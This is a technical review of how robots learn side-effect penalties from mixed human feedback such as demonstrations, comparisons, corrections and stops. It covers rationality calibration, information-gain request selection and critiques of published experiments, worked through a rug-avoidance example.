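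A single corrupted demonstration made the robot perform worse, despite 384 other pieces of feedback. The robot scored 92, 82 and 90 on the three grids when it learned from comparisons and ratings alone, but 38, 50 and 73 when it learned from all four feedback types, including the corrupted demonstration.

One reason is that a demonstration is a long series of choices, and at an assumed β of 10 the model treats nearly all of them as deliberate. Another may be the published training objective, which averages the log-likelihood within each feedback type before adding the types together, so one demonstration can count as much as all 64 comparisons. Under the product rule, each comparison would count in full.

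In the rug example, suppose 64 comparisons fit a penalty of 3 and the person's only demonstration goes over the rug. With the correct β values, the product rule lowers the estimate from 3 to 2.99. If the robot averages within each feedback type first, the estimate falls to 2.52.

The test doesn't separate the effect of misinterpreting feedback from the effect of getting almost no information from it. A person with β = 0.01 chooses almost at random, so the corrupted feedback had both problems. Including a model set to the true noise level would have separated them. Errors by a factor of 100 or 500 are also much larger than a calibrated robot is likely to make. With ten runs per cell, the standard errors for corrupted demonstrations are 13 points on the cliff grid and 17 on the sparse one. The figures for the sparse grid would result from five complete successes and five failures.

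In the rug example, designers should calibrate comparisons before demonstrations. The robot receives equally large numbers of comparisons and demonstrations, the true penalty is 3, and one of the robot's two β values is wrong by a factor of two.

| Type with the wrong β̂ | Estimate if β̂ is half the true value | Estimate if β̂ is twice the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (true β = 0.5) | 3.04 | 2.84 |
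| Comparisons (true β = 2) | 3.68 | 2.52 |

The combined estimate is roughly an average of the estimates each feedback type would give by itself, weighted by how much information the model attributes to it. Comparisons get most of the weight here, so an error in their β distorts the estimate most. In the grids, the same was true of the single demonstration.

Calibration effort should therefore go first to the feedback type that most influences the result. A designer can identify it by leaving out each type in turn and checking how much the estimate changes. This takes only computing time, so it doesn't try anyone's patience the way calibration questions do.

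The table also shows that the advice to underestimate β is safer when limited to the less informative feedback type. Overestimating β for that type distorts what is inferred from it and gives it more weight. Underestimating β also distorts the inference but reduces its weight, so the more informative type can correct most of the error. If a household has the patience to calibrate β only for comparisons, it is reasonable to guess low for demonstrations.

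Baur and colleagues mention that the model could infer the noise settings together with the reward, but they did not test this. One could try it with the rug robot, because the task cost is known and there are several detours of different lengths.

### When answers are not independent

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the answers are independent given the penalty. Twenty answers from a tired person in one evening are less informative than twenty independent ones. If each pair has a correlation of 0.1 beyond what the penalty explains, the standard formula for clustered samples makes them worth about seven independent answers. Combining feedback types doesn't remove this problem if the same mistake affects all of them. For example, someone who wrongly thinks the robot's wheels are clean will cross the rug in demonstrations, prefer crossing in comparisons and leave the off switch alone,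 and the robot will treat these as three independent pieces of evidence that crossing the rug is acceptable.

Independence also fails when the person decides which type of feedback to give. During training, a designer can ask for demonstrations one day and comparisons the next, and Jeon and colleagues consider independence a natural assumption there. But at home, an owner who sees the robot heading for the rug can push it or switch it off, and switching it off also means deciding not to push it.

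Jeon and colleagues model this as two noisy-rational choices. The person first chooses a type, then an option within it:

P(type i) = exp(β₀ × Vᵢ) / sum of exp(β₀ × Vⱼ) over all available types j

Vᵢ is the person's expected reward from using type i, given how reliably they use it. The new parameter β₀ measures how carefully they choose between types. The likelihood of the feedback is P(type i) times the usual probability of the chosen option within that type.

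In the rug example, suppose a push can only make the robot clip the corner. Clipping the corner is worth 3.3 − w/2, crossing the rug is worth 4 − w, and switching the robot off is worth 0. If a perfectly rational person switches the robot off when they could have pushed it, w is at least 6.6. If the switch were their only option, the same choice would show only that w is at least 4. If they push the robot instead, w is at most 6.6. The robot would miss this upper limit if it ignored the person's option to switch it off.

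When the feedback is noisy, ignoring the choice of feedback type can even move the estimate in the wrong direction. In one example, the penalty is 5 or 8 with equal probability, β is 0.5 for both the switch and the push, and β₀ is 2. Within each type, the person could also have left the robot alone.

| What the person does | Probability of w = 8, ignoring the choice of type | Probability of w = 8, including it |
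|---|---|---|
| Switches the robot off | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Pushes it to the corner | 0.54 | 0.21 |

On its own, a push suggests that the person cares about the rug, so it slightly favors the higher penalty. But at w = 8, even clipping the corner is worse than standing still, so a careful person would have used the switch instead of pushing.

Jeon and colleagues tested the model in a grid where a robot had to reach a goal without crossing lava. A simulated person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. One robot learned from the person's choice between these two types of feedback, and another ignored that choice. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so switching off was best, and the robot that considered the choice became more certain that lava was bad. In the other layout, a correction was best, and this robot inferred from the person's decision not to switch it off that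 reaching the goal mattered. In both layouts, it had lower regret in new environments than the robot that ignored the choice, and the gap widened as β₀ increased. The two did equally well at β₀ = 0, because the choice then carries no information.

These robots knew the true β₀. In a further test with 50 random rewards, the researchers gave the robot wrong values of β₀ between 0 and 10. If the person chose between types with at least moderate care (a β₀ of 2.5 or more), the exact value the robot assumed made little difference to its beliefs. If the person chose at random and the robot assumed care, its beliefs were far off and its expected regret was high. In the table above, for example, the correct probability of w = 8 after a push from someone who picks a type at random is 0.54, but a robot that assumes β₀ = 2 puts it at 0.21.

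People often choose a feedback type for reasons unrelated to the rug. An owner with both arms full of groceries may nudge the off switch with an elbow because they can't push the robot. Another may not know that pushing is possible. Jeon and colleagues suggest including effort in the model, which would account for the groceries if the robot could see them, but not for the owner who doesn't know about pushing. They also recommend dropping the first stage for anyone who seems to choose types poorly.

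A designer can check this during calibration by telling the person the penalty, offering both the switch and the push, and counting how often the person uses the one that leads to the better result. If they do so only about half the time, the robot should set β₀ to 0 and learn only from the feedback they gave within the type they used, not from which type they chose.

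## Choosing which kind of feedback to ask for next

During training, a robot can choose which kind of feedback to request. It can ask for a demonstration, ask a person to compare two paths, or announce a plan and see whether the person stops it. The standard approach is to estimate how much each request would reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward, then make the request with the largest expected reduction.

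### Expected information gain

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that the robot can predict with certainty has an entropy of 0. Both Jeon and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues propose choosing the request with the highest expected information gain. This is the current entropy of the robot's beliefs minus their average entropy after the answer. It also equals

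information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the penalty, and it comes entirely from noise in the person's answers. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

An older method chooses questions only by how hard it is for the robot to predict the answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that this method rates a question with two identical paths among the best possible, because nobody can predict which path the person will pick. Such a question has an information gain of 0, since even knowing the penalty wouldn't help to predict the answer.

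Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a rug penalty of 1 and a rug penalty of 3. It can ask the person for a comparison, where their β is 2, or a demonstration, where their β is 0.5. In either case, the person's only options are crossing the rug and taking a detour that lowers the reward by 2.

| | Comparison | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
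| Uncertainty if it knew the penalty | 0.53 bits | 0.96 bits |
| Information gain | 0.47 bits | 0.04 bits |

The robot should ask for the comparison, which it expects to be about eleven times as informative.

β enters this procedure twice. The robot first uses it to predict how much an answer would teach, and then to update its beliefs once the person has answered. A robot that assumes β = 1 for both types expects 0.16 bits from either, so it has no reason to prefer the comparison. If the person then picks the detour, the robot raises the probability of w = 3 to 0.73, whichever type it asked for. The correct figure is 0.88 after a comparison and 0.62 after a demonstration.

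Overestimating β also makes a request look better than it is. If the robot assumes β = 5 for the demonstration, it expects to gain 0.94 bits. The entropy of its belief about the penalty will fall by that much, but 38% of the time it will end up 99% sure of the wrong penalty. Information gain measures how much more certain the robot expects to become, which is useful only if its model of the person is about right.

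### Should demonstrations come first?

A common approach is to start with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) uses demonstrations to roughly estimate the reward, which narrows down the comparisons worth asking about. According to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a comparison between two paths can provide at most 1 bit of information. A demonstration can provide more, because the person chooses from many more options.

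*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* reports simulations in which a single demonstration reduced the number of comparisons the robot needed. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the robot learned the reward about as accurately as it did from 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a landing task and 20 in a robot arm task. In the arm task, where good demonstrations are harder to give, three demonstrations gave worse results than one.

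The paper also has a theorem in favor of this order. If the robot will receive certain demonstrations anyway, it should wait for them before choosing its comparisons, because it can then choose better ones. This argument is sound for one comparison, but for a longer series the proof works only if making the best choice at each step produces the best series overall, which is not guaranteed. The theorem also doesn't help a robot decide whether to request a demonstration or a comparison next.

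Jeon and colleagues let a robot choose which kind of feedback to ask for next in simulated grids, where it had to learn how much a person valued each of three colors. They tested 50 true rewards, and the robot made ten requests for each. Demonstrations were best at first, and comparisons were best later. Using both led to lower regret than using demonstrations alone, and it took fewer requests to get there than using comparisons alone.

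The robot treated all feedback as free of errors and discarded every reward that contradicted an answer, so it did not use β. The scoring also favored demonstrations, because the researchers scored a demonstration by the average number of rewards it would leave, but a comparison by the larger of the numbers its two answers would leave.

Ghosal and colleagues computed the information gain of the best demonstration, comparison and stop at different values of β, using the same β for all three. Demonstrations were the most informative when the person was reliable, but less informative than comparisons when the person was very noisy. The common recipe can therefore be wrong even if demonstrations are no noisier than comparisons.

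### A proof in favor of comparisons

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, from July 2026, studies machine teaching, in which a teacher who already knows the reward selects feedback to convey it. The paper measures ambiguity by the volume of rewards still consistent with the feedback, and proves that comparisons leave less ambiguity than demonstrations, corrections or stops.

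The proof assumes that the teacher never makes mistakes, can give unlimited feedback, and can compare any two paths, even if they start in different places. A demonstration shows that one path is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. Under these assumptions, the teacher could give the same information by comparing that path with each alternative, so comparisons never leave more ambiguity than demonstrations.

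To show that they leave strictly less, the paper assumes that at least one comparison reveals something the other feedback type does not. This assumption usually holds when the other type is demonstrations. For example, a perfect demonstrator who takes the usual detour sets no upper limit on w, but a comparison between the rug and a longer detour can set one. The demonstrator could not have revealed this limit, because both of those paths are worse than the one they took.

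The assumption is more restrictive for corrections. If every path starts at the same door, unlimited corrections can rank all the paths just as comparisons can, so the advantage disappears.

The same paper tested 1 to 20 randomly chosen pieces of error-free feedback in a grid with two features. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every amount tested, although comparisons came close at 15 or more pieces.

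| Setting | More informative type |
|---|---|
| Up to ten error-free requests, chosen by the robot | Demonstrations early, comparisons later |
| One request, equal β for both types | Comparisons at low β, demonstrations at high β |
| Up to 20 error-free pieces, chosen at random | Demonstrations |
| Unlimited error-free feedback, any two paths comparable | Comparisons |

These results are compatible. A demonstration combines many judgments in one piece of feedback, which is useful when feedback is scarce and the person is reliable. With unlimited questions, only what all the answers can reveal together matters. Noise also weakens demonstrations, but for a different reason.

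### Why noise favors comparisons

A noisy demonstrator often chooses something uninformative. Suppose the robot again thinks w is 1 or 3, and the person can also clip the corner of the rug, which has a reward of 3.3 − w/2. At β = 0.5, the person clips the corner 36% of the time under either penalty, so the robot learns nothing from that choice. Asking the person to compare just the detour and the rug removes that option. For these two values of w, the comparison is more informative than the demonstration at every finite β above 0, provided β is the same for both.

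A different weakness of comparisons is that the robot may ask about the wrong thing. Ghosal and colleagues built a toy model that includes both problems. In a household version, the person cares about exactly one of three objects and wants the robot either close to it or far from it, so there are six possible rewards.

For each object, the demonstrator has two bold options, going right up to it or staying as far away as possible, and 20 cautious ones, ten in each direction. If the person cares about that object, a bold option is worth 2 in the right direction and −2 in the wrong one, while a cautious option is worth 0.5 or −0.5. Options that concern the other objects are worth 0. (The original model gives them a small positive reward.) A comparison shows the two bold options for one object. The information gains are:

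| β for both types | Comparison | Demonstration | Chance that the demonstrator picks a bold option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 bits | 0.04 bits | 10% |
| 1 | 0.29 bits | 0.19 bits | 16% |
| 2 | 0.33 bits | 1.07 bits | 45% |

At β = 0.5, the demonstrator picks a bold option barely more often than the 9% expected from random choice, so most demonstrations are cautious and reveal little. In the comparison, the person must choose between the two bold options, so their answer is clearer if they care about that object.

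But two-thirds of the time, the person doesn't care about the object in the comparison and answers at random, so a comparison gives at most a third of a bit, however reliable the person is. A reliable demonstrator usually makes a choice that reveals both the object and the direction, so demonstrations are more informative at β = 2. In the example that Ghosal and colleagues plotted, demonstrations overtake comparisons at about β = 1.

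The toy model also helps explain why the best type of feedback can change during training. Once the robot knows which object matters, it can no longer ask about the wrong one, and comparisons are better at any β. If the demonstrator is reliable, the robot should therefore ask for demonstrations first and comparisons later, which is the order Jeon and colleagues found. With a very noisy demonstrator, it should ask for comparisons from the start.

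Which feedback to ask for next depends on what the robot still has to learn about side effects. If it has identified the rug as the problem and needs only the size of the penalty, comparisons are the natural choice. If the side effect could involve any of fifty things in the room, a careful demonstration can narrow the list much faster than comparisons.

### Which use of β matters more?

β affects both which feedback a robot requests and how it interprets the answer, so Ghosal and colleagues tested the two uses separately. They compared four simulated robots. The first used the correct β values for both, the second only for choosing requests, the third only for interpreting answers, and the fourth used a default value for both.

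| True β values | Default | Use for which the correct β mattered more |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations 0.1, comparisons 10, stops 1 | 1 | Choosing requests |
| Demonstrations 1, comparisons 0.5, stops 0.1 | 10 | Interpreting answers |
| Comparisons highest, all below the default | Too high for every type | Choosing requests, but interpretation also mattered |

In the first case, a robot that uses the default β to choose its requests doesn't account for comparisons being far more reliable than demonstrations. A robot that chooses correctly asks for comparisons, and underestimating their β as 1 (the default) instead of 10 then matters less.

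In the second case, the default β leads the robot to ask mainly for demonstrations, which are also the most reliable type. This choice does little harm, but the robot interprets each demonstration as if the person were ten times as reliable as they are. In the third case, the robot needs the correct β to discover that it should ask for comparisons, and if it then interprets them with the default β, it overestimates their reliability.

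The first result could be too optimistic for a side-effect penalty, because the candidate rewards were again all the same size, which hides the main harm from underestimating β. If the robot assumes that β for comparisons is 1 when it is actually 10, and keeps asking about a detour that lowers the reward by 2, its estimate of the penalty approaches 12 instead of the true value of 3.

Choosing questions by information gain should reduce this error. The most informative detour usually lowers the reward by about as much as the robot's current estimate of the penalty. When the estimate is 12, the robot would ask about a detour that lowers the reward by about 12, and a person with w = 3 would almost always choose the rug, which pushes the estimate back down. As the questions move closer to the true penalty, the answers depend less on the assumed β.

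The correct β is therefore useful for both purposes. In the user study described earlier, fitting β also helped most when the robot chose its own requests.

### Choosing the room as well

What the robot can learn also depends on where it asks for feedback. If a room has no rug, no amount of feedback there will reveal w. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves more generally that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave ambiguity that feedback in another would remove.

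Its teaching method first selects a small set of environments that together allow as many different constraints on the reward as possible, then selects feedback within them. In simple grids and in grids with lava, the selected feedback led to zero or nearly zero regret in new layouts, while the same amount of random feedback led to more regret.

Stops required the most environments in the lava grids, an average of 12 compared with 5.5 for demonstrations, because each stop gives information only about the path the robot was on. But when the feedback was random, stops led to lower regret than comparisons in these grids. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched. A stop can therefore be more useful than a badly chosen comparison when the side effect is rare.

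The method needs a teacher who knows the true reward and makes no mistakes, so a robot can't use it directly to learn an unknown penalty. A designer could still use the idea to choose test rooms, for example by including detours of several lengths.

### Counting the person's time and effort

The request with the highest information gain may also be the most tiring. Jeon and colleagues note that a robot can include such costs, and Ghosal and colleagues leave them to future work. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* subtracts a cost from the information gain of each comparison:

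value of a question = information gain − cost

For example, the cost can reflect how long the question takes to answer or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The robot stops asking when even the best question has a negative value.

The same formula works across feedback types. In the household example at β = 2, a demonstration provides 1.07 bits and a comparison 0.33. Suppose the demonstration takes a minute and the comparison 10 seconds. If the designer subtracts 0.01 bits for each second the feedback takes, the demonstration scores 0.47 and the comparison 0.23, so the robot should ask for the demonstration. At 0.02 bits per second, the demonstration scores −0.13 and the comparison 0.13, so the robot should ask for the comparison. The designer has to choose this rate, since no theory supplies it.

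*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) chooses among demonstrations, preferences, corrections and other types of interaction, with costs that a designer can adjust. Anand and Saisubramanian apply the same idea to side effects and also consider which types of feedback are available.

An answer can provide many bits in a few seconds without changing what the robot does. If the robot is unsure whether w is 10 or 50, asking which can provide almost a full bit. But if the goal is worth 4 and the robot can always stay where it is, it won't cross the rug under either penalty. A designer who cares about regret could instead estimate how much each answer would improve the robot's decisions, though this takes more computation because the robot has to plan again for every possible answer.

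### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker and colleagues, October 2026) combines demonstrations and comparisons in a more targeted way. The standard approach starts from the demonstrations when choosing comparisons, even if the person neglected something, such as a laptop near the robot's path. If the demonstrations misleadingly suggest that the laptop doesn't matter, the robot has to use its first questions to correct that mistake.

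The new method sorts the features of the task into three groups before it asks anything, and gives each a different prior:

- For features that the person demonstrated consistently, the robot keeps what it learned.
- For relevant features that varied a lot between demonstrations, it discards what it learned and starts with no opinion.
- For features that a language model judges irrelevant, it assumes a weight close to zero.

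The robot is now most uncertain about the features that the person neglected, so the comparisons with the highest information gain are mostly about those features. It can also name a feature it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on it. In that case, it assumes that the named feature has its usual β and all other features have a β of 0. It uses these values to choose the question and to interpret the answer.

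In simulations with a robot arm, the new prior improved the learned reward over the standard approach by an average of 13% after five comparisons and 11% after ten, with the largest improvement, 31%, after four. In a study with 12 people, the new prior and the explanation each led to a significantly better reward after ten comparisons, and using both worked best. Participants also found the questions easier with an explanation, and rated their workload at about 17 out of 100, compared with 25 without one.

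The study gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, used simulated demonstrations, and told participants what the robot should take into account. It therefore shows that targeted questions help when the robot already has the correct list, but it doesn't test whether the robot can infer that list from a real person's demonstrations.

People also rated comparisons as much less physically demanding than guiding the arm by hand (4 against 32 out of 100). The difference in overall workload, 17 against 24, was not statistically significant. Different groups of people rated the two methods. Comparisons seem to reduce mainly physical effort, so their advantage may be smaller for someone who demonstrates with a joystick.

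Focusing on one feature can make a penalty harder to learn. In some simulations, the learned reward got worse after the first few questions with an explanation, because the answers gave no information about how to balance the neglected feature against the others. If a person compares the rug and the detour while thinking only about the rug, the detour doesn't affect their choice, and the answers again determine only the product βw.

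The robot will also get w wrong if the person doesn't follow the instruction. Suppose w is 3 and β is 2, and the person still takes the detour's cost of 2 into account. They will choose the detour 88% of the time. A robot that assumes they are thinking only about the rug will estimate the penalty as 1 instead of 3.

Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot learns about the neglected feature, but they have not tested when to do so. In the rug example, the robot could first ask the person to look for wheel marks, to find out whether the person minds them at all. It could then offer detours of different lengths and ask the person to weigh the marks against the extra time.

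## Tests on side effects

In most of the experiments so far, a robot learned a whole reward. Some researchers have tested robots that, like the rug robot, learn only a side-effect penalty, but their methods don't use a rationality level. These methods turn each answer into a label, such as "unacceptable", and treat the label as correct.

### What each answer makes the robot believe

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) studies a robot that pushes a box across a room as fast as possible and dirties a rug on the way. Unless the person giving feedback states an exact penalty, an acceptable action gets a penalty of 0 and an unacceptable one gets 10, the largest penalty in the problem. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then predicts the penalty in situations the robot has not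 asked about.

| Feedback | What the robot concludes | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty for a random action | The stated number is correct | People can rarely give an exact number |
| Strict approval | Every disapproved action is as bad as possible | Mild damage looks severe |
| Lenient approval | Every approved action is harmless | Mild damage goes unnoticed |
| Correction | The person's action is fine and all others in that state are unacceptable | Harmless alternatives get the full penalty |
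| Demonstration | The robot's action is unacceptable wherever it differs from the person's | Harmless differences get the full penalty, and places off the demonstrated route get no label |

In simulations of this task and a driving task, corrections reduced the damage with the fewest requests. Strict approval of random actions also worked well after 500 questions. More demonstrations did not always help. When every route caused some damage, strict approval did worse, because the robot had to pick the milder kind of damage but couldn't tell which kind was milder.

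The robot also learned badly when the researchers removed the floor surface from its description of the world. To the robot, people then seemed to accept pushing the box in some places and reject it in others for no reason. If a fifth of the floor is rug, a forest that averages these answers predicts a penalty of 2 for every push. A detour takes more pushes and so has a higher total penalty, which is why the robot still goes straight across the rug.

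These robots reduce damage as far as possible without losing more than a fixed amount of task reward, called the slack, instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. The smallest slack that prevents all damage is the best task reward minus the best task reward without harmful actions, which is 4 − 2 = 2 for the rug. With only one side effect, the size of the penalty doesn't matter, so the robot doesn't need β to estimate it. But someone still has to decide how much a clean rug is worth. If the detour reduced the task reward by 3.5, the calculated slack would be 3.5, and the robot would give up that much to prevent damage of only 3.

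### Adaptive feedback selection

Anand and Saisubramanian add a separate label for mild side effects and let the robot choose where to ask and in which format. Besides approvals, corrections and demonstrations, it can ask which of two actions is safer. In the annotated versions of approval and correction, the person also states how severe the side effect is. The robot repeats these steps:

1. Group the states into clusters with similar features, such as "vase on carpet".
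2. Pick some states from every cluster, and more from clusters where the latest feedback contradicted the robot's predictions.
3. Choose a feedback format and ask about those states.
4. If the person answers, turn the answers into labels of no, mild or severe side effect, and retrain a random forest on all the labels.
5. Subtract the cost of the request from the budget, even if the person didn't answer.

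When the budget runs out, the robot converts the predicted labels into penalties of 0, 5 and 10 and plans with them. The designer chooses these numbers, so the robot learns only which label applies where. The rug's true penalty is 3, so either nonzero value would be too high.

The robot knows in advance how much effort each feedback format takes and how likely the person is to answer. These numbers can represent someone who is busy or finds demonstrations tiring, but not someone who answers promptly and gets it wrong, because the method assumes every answer is accurate.

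### The selection formula

The robot picks the format with the highest score:

score = P(answer) / (V × cost) + √(log t / (n + a small constant))

Here t is the current round number and n is the number of times the person has answered in that format, so the second term favors formats the robot has rarely used. V is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the labels collected so far and the forest's predictions after retraining.

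The 2024 preprint and the February 2026 journal version by Anand et al. both call V the information gain and describe the chosen format as the most informative. But the formula divides by V, so a higher V lowers the first term of the score. If two formats each cost 5 and get an answer 60% of the time, the first term is 1.2 for the one with V = 0.1 and 0.3 for the one with V = 0.4.

An earlier workshop paper, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), resolves the contradiction by explaining that a lower V means the format helped the robot learn. V is therefore the mismatch that remains after training, and on that reading dividing by it makes sense.

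A small mismatch can also mean that the robot learned nothing new. For example, V is 0 if the robot already expects every action to be safe and the answers agree. Contradictory answers are harder for the forest to fit, so V may rise for an unreliable format. This gives the formula some accidental protection against noise, but not against answers that are consistently wrong.

The journal version also compares only the share of actions with each label in each state. If the person marks "left" as severe and the forest predicts "right" instead, the shares are equal and V is 0. As printed, the method starts with V = 0 for every format and so divides by zero. The code presumably avoids this.

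The costs in the workshop simulations are also open to question. Approval had the highest cost, at 9, and demonstration the lowest, at 5. In a later study by Anand and Saisubramanian, 30 participants instead rated the workload of approval lowest, at 2.11 out of 7, and that of demonstration highest, at 2.62.

### Noise assumptions in the labeling rules

A method without β still makes assumptions about how people choose. Suppose the robot is at the edge of the rug and only one of its four possible moves leads onto it. The person corrects the robot by choosing one of the three safe moves. The robot labels the move onto the rug as severe, which is too harsh but correctly marks the move as bad. It also labels the other two safe moves as severe.

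If the person picks evenly among the safe moves on different occasions, each one gets the wrong label two times out of three. Asking for more corrections in the same place doesn't help, although answers about ordinary floor elsewhere may outweigh these labels. The noisy-choice formula avoids the problem because it allows ties, even with an infinite β. The labeling rule therefore assumes both that the person is perfectly rational and that only one move is acceptable.

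Rankings have a similar flaw. When two actions are equally safe, the person picks either one, and the robot marks the other as unacceptable. If one action out of four is harmful, half of all pairs contain two safe actions, and each of these pairs produces a false "severe" label. If both actions in a pair are harmful, the robot marks one as harmless, which is a more dangerous mistake. A robot using the noisy-choice formula would learn nothing from a choice between two equally harmful or equally safe actions.

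With demonstrations, the robot labels its own move as severe whenever the person makes a different one, even if both are safe. With corrections, it treats every move the person doesn't interrupt as acceptable, which assumes the person is always watching.

Random mistakes may do less harm than these rules. The forest uses only a few features, so each label is in effect decided by a majority vote over many answers about similar situations. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of 15 independent answers is right 99.6% of the time. The size of the majority doesn't affect the label, and the designer has already fixed the sizes of the penalties, so the method has much less need for a noise model.

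### Results in four simulated domains

Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four domains:

- **Navigation:** a robot crosses a city, where driving over grass is mild and driving over grass with puddles is severe.
- **Vase:** a robot hurries to a goal past vases on carpet (mild) and on a hard floor (severe).
- **Push:** a robot pushes a box through hazard zones and can prevent damage by wrapping the box first.
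- **Freeway:** in this Atari game, a chicken crosses a road, and being hit by a car is severe.

The researchers compared the adaptive method with a robot that ignored side effects, an "oracle" that knew the true penalties, and the β-based method of Ghosal and colleagues. Three other robots always used the format that needed the least human effort, always used the format most likely to get an answer, or used the adaptive method in randomly chosen states. The adaptive method caused about as much damage as the best of the other learning methods, or less.

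Avoiding damage made the tasks take longer. The table gives the average task cost, without penalties, in the three domains that both versions of the paper include.

| Robot | Navigation | Vase | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| β-based | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive, 2024 preprint | 49.2 | 63.0 | 46.2 |
| Adaptive, 2026 journal version | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
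| Oracle | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

In the preprint's vase domain, the adaptive robot's task cost was 75% higher than that of the robot that ignored side effects, and also higher than the oracle's. Both versions of the paper describe the effect on task performance as not substantial, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Only the adaptive method's results changed between the versions.

In Freeway, the adaptive robot's task cost was 1,726.5, less than half the oracle's 3,759.8. The oracle has full knowledge and should not do this much worse, so it's unclear what the comparison measures. The journal version leaves Freeway out.

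A low task cost can mean that the robot broke more vases. The workshop paper reports how many it broke when some damage was unavoidable. The last column below adds 5 for each vase broken on carpet and 10 for each one broken on a hard floor.

| Robot | Broken on carpet | Broken on hard floor | Task cost | Total with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 6.78 | 4.83 | 36.0 | 118.2 |
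| β-based | 0.82 | 5.14 | 37.1 | 92.6 |
| Adaptive | 0.66 | 1.33 | 46.9 | 63.5 |
| Oracle | 1.97 | 1.09 | 53.1 | 73.8 |

By this measure, the extra task cost was worth it. However, the β-based robot's hard-floor count has a standard error of 3.2, which corresponds to 32 points in the last column, so the difference between it and the adaptive robot could be due to chance. Chance could also explain why the adaptive robot beat the oracle.

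### Single formats, pairs and their order

When the robot used only one feedback format, corrections reduced damage with the fewest requests, but they require constant supervision. Demonstrations were less effective. Approvals took many more requests, and so did combining plain with annotated approvals. Approvals and rankings worked much better when combined with corrections.

The order of the feedback types also mattered. Demonstrations followed by corrections worked better in the push domain, while the reverse order worked better in the vase domain when damage was unavoidable. Order matters here because earlier answers affect which states the robot asks about next, whereas a product of likelihoods is the same in any order. Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose because, they argue, designers usually can't work out the best order in advance.

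The workshop paper also measured how well each format identified side effects. It used the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and rewards finding side effects without raising false alarms. These are the scores for the vase domain with unavoidable damage:

| Format | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 0 | 0.50 |
| Annotated corrections | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Approval | 0 | 0.40 |
| Annotated approval | 0 | 0.40 |
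| Demonstrations | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Plain corrections and approvals can't identify mild damage because every unacceptable action gets the label "severe". Annotated approval should have fixed this, but it scored exactly the same as plain approval, and the paper does not explain why. Annotated corrections alone beat the adaptive method, so mixing formats was unnecessary in this domain.

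The paper also tested gaze (where people look) as a source of feedback in Freeway. A classifier trained on gaze was right 98.68% of the time but had an F1 score of 0 for severe side effects. The data contain about 300,000 safe states and 4,000 dangerous ones, so always answering "safe" would be just as accurate.

### How fair was the comparison with β?

The simulated person chose only among safe actions, picking better ones more often according to the noisy-choice formula with β = 1. If the formula had also covered harmful actions, the person would have chosen the rug over the usual detour 27% of the time. The tests therefore can't show how much a noise model helps when people make mistakes about side effects.

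The adaptive method had two further advantages. First, it planned with the true penalties, 5 and 10, while the β-based method apparently had to learn them. Second, the problems were small. The vase domain had only three combinations of features to label, so three accurate annotated answers could have been enough, and the robot's budget of 400 allowed more than 40 rounds of questions.

The β-based robot also failed in a way that a wrong β doesn't easily explain. In the workshop paper's box-pushing task, it could have prevented all damage by wrapping the box at a cost of 1, but it caused 18.6 mild side effects on average, while the adaptive robot caused none. If it planned well, it must have penalized each mild side effect by less than about 0.05, when the true penalty was 5. Someone who always chooses the safe action should raise the estimated penalty, whatever β the robot assumes. The problem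 was more likely in how the method represented the penalties, and Anand and Saisubramanian note that its reward did not fully model them.

The study with 30 people comes closer to a fair test because real people can make mistakes. Participants taught a robot arm to deliver a toy and a box without hitting fragile objects, and each tried four methods.

| Method | Mean penalty | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
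| Adaptive | 3.83 | 1.21 |
| β-based | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 0.37 |
| Adaptive, random states | 11.55 | 1.57 |

Anand and Saisubramanian take this as confirmation that their method causes fewer side effects than the others. Its advantage is clear over random states and demonstrations alone, but not over the β-based method. Since every participant's β-based robot got the same penalty, the difference of 1.17 has a standard error of 1.21 (p ≈ 0.34). The adaptive robot's results also varied so much that some participants must have got a penalty above 5. In this study, choosing which states to ask about made a much larger difference than replacing the β-based method.

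### A test with people who make mistakes

A better test would keep the vase and push domains but let the simulated person choose harmful actions too. Each feedback format would have its own β, such as 2 for rankings and 0.5 for demonstrations. The true penalties would vary between trials, and no robot would know them in advance.

In the first stage, every robot would receive the same answers about the same states and use the same features and planner. They would differ only in how they interpret the answers:

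- with the original labeling rules
- with labeling rules that allow ties and leave uncertain actions unlabeled
- with the noisy-choice formula and one shared β
- with a β for each format, estimated by calibration
- with the true β for each format

Comparing the first two robots would show how much harm the labeling rules themselves cause. Comparing the last three would show what separate noise levels add and how much is lost when they have to be estimated. In a second stage, each robot would choose its own questions, and the calibrated robot's calibration questions would count against the same budget.

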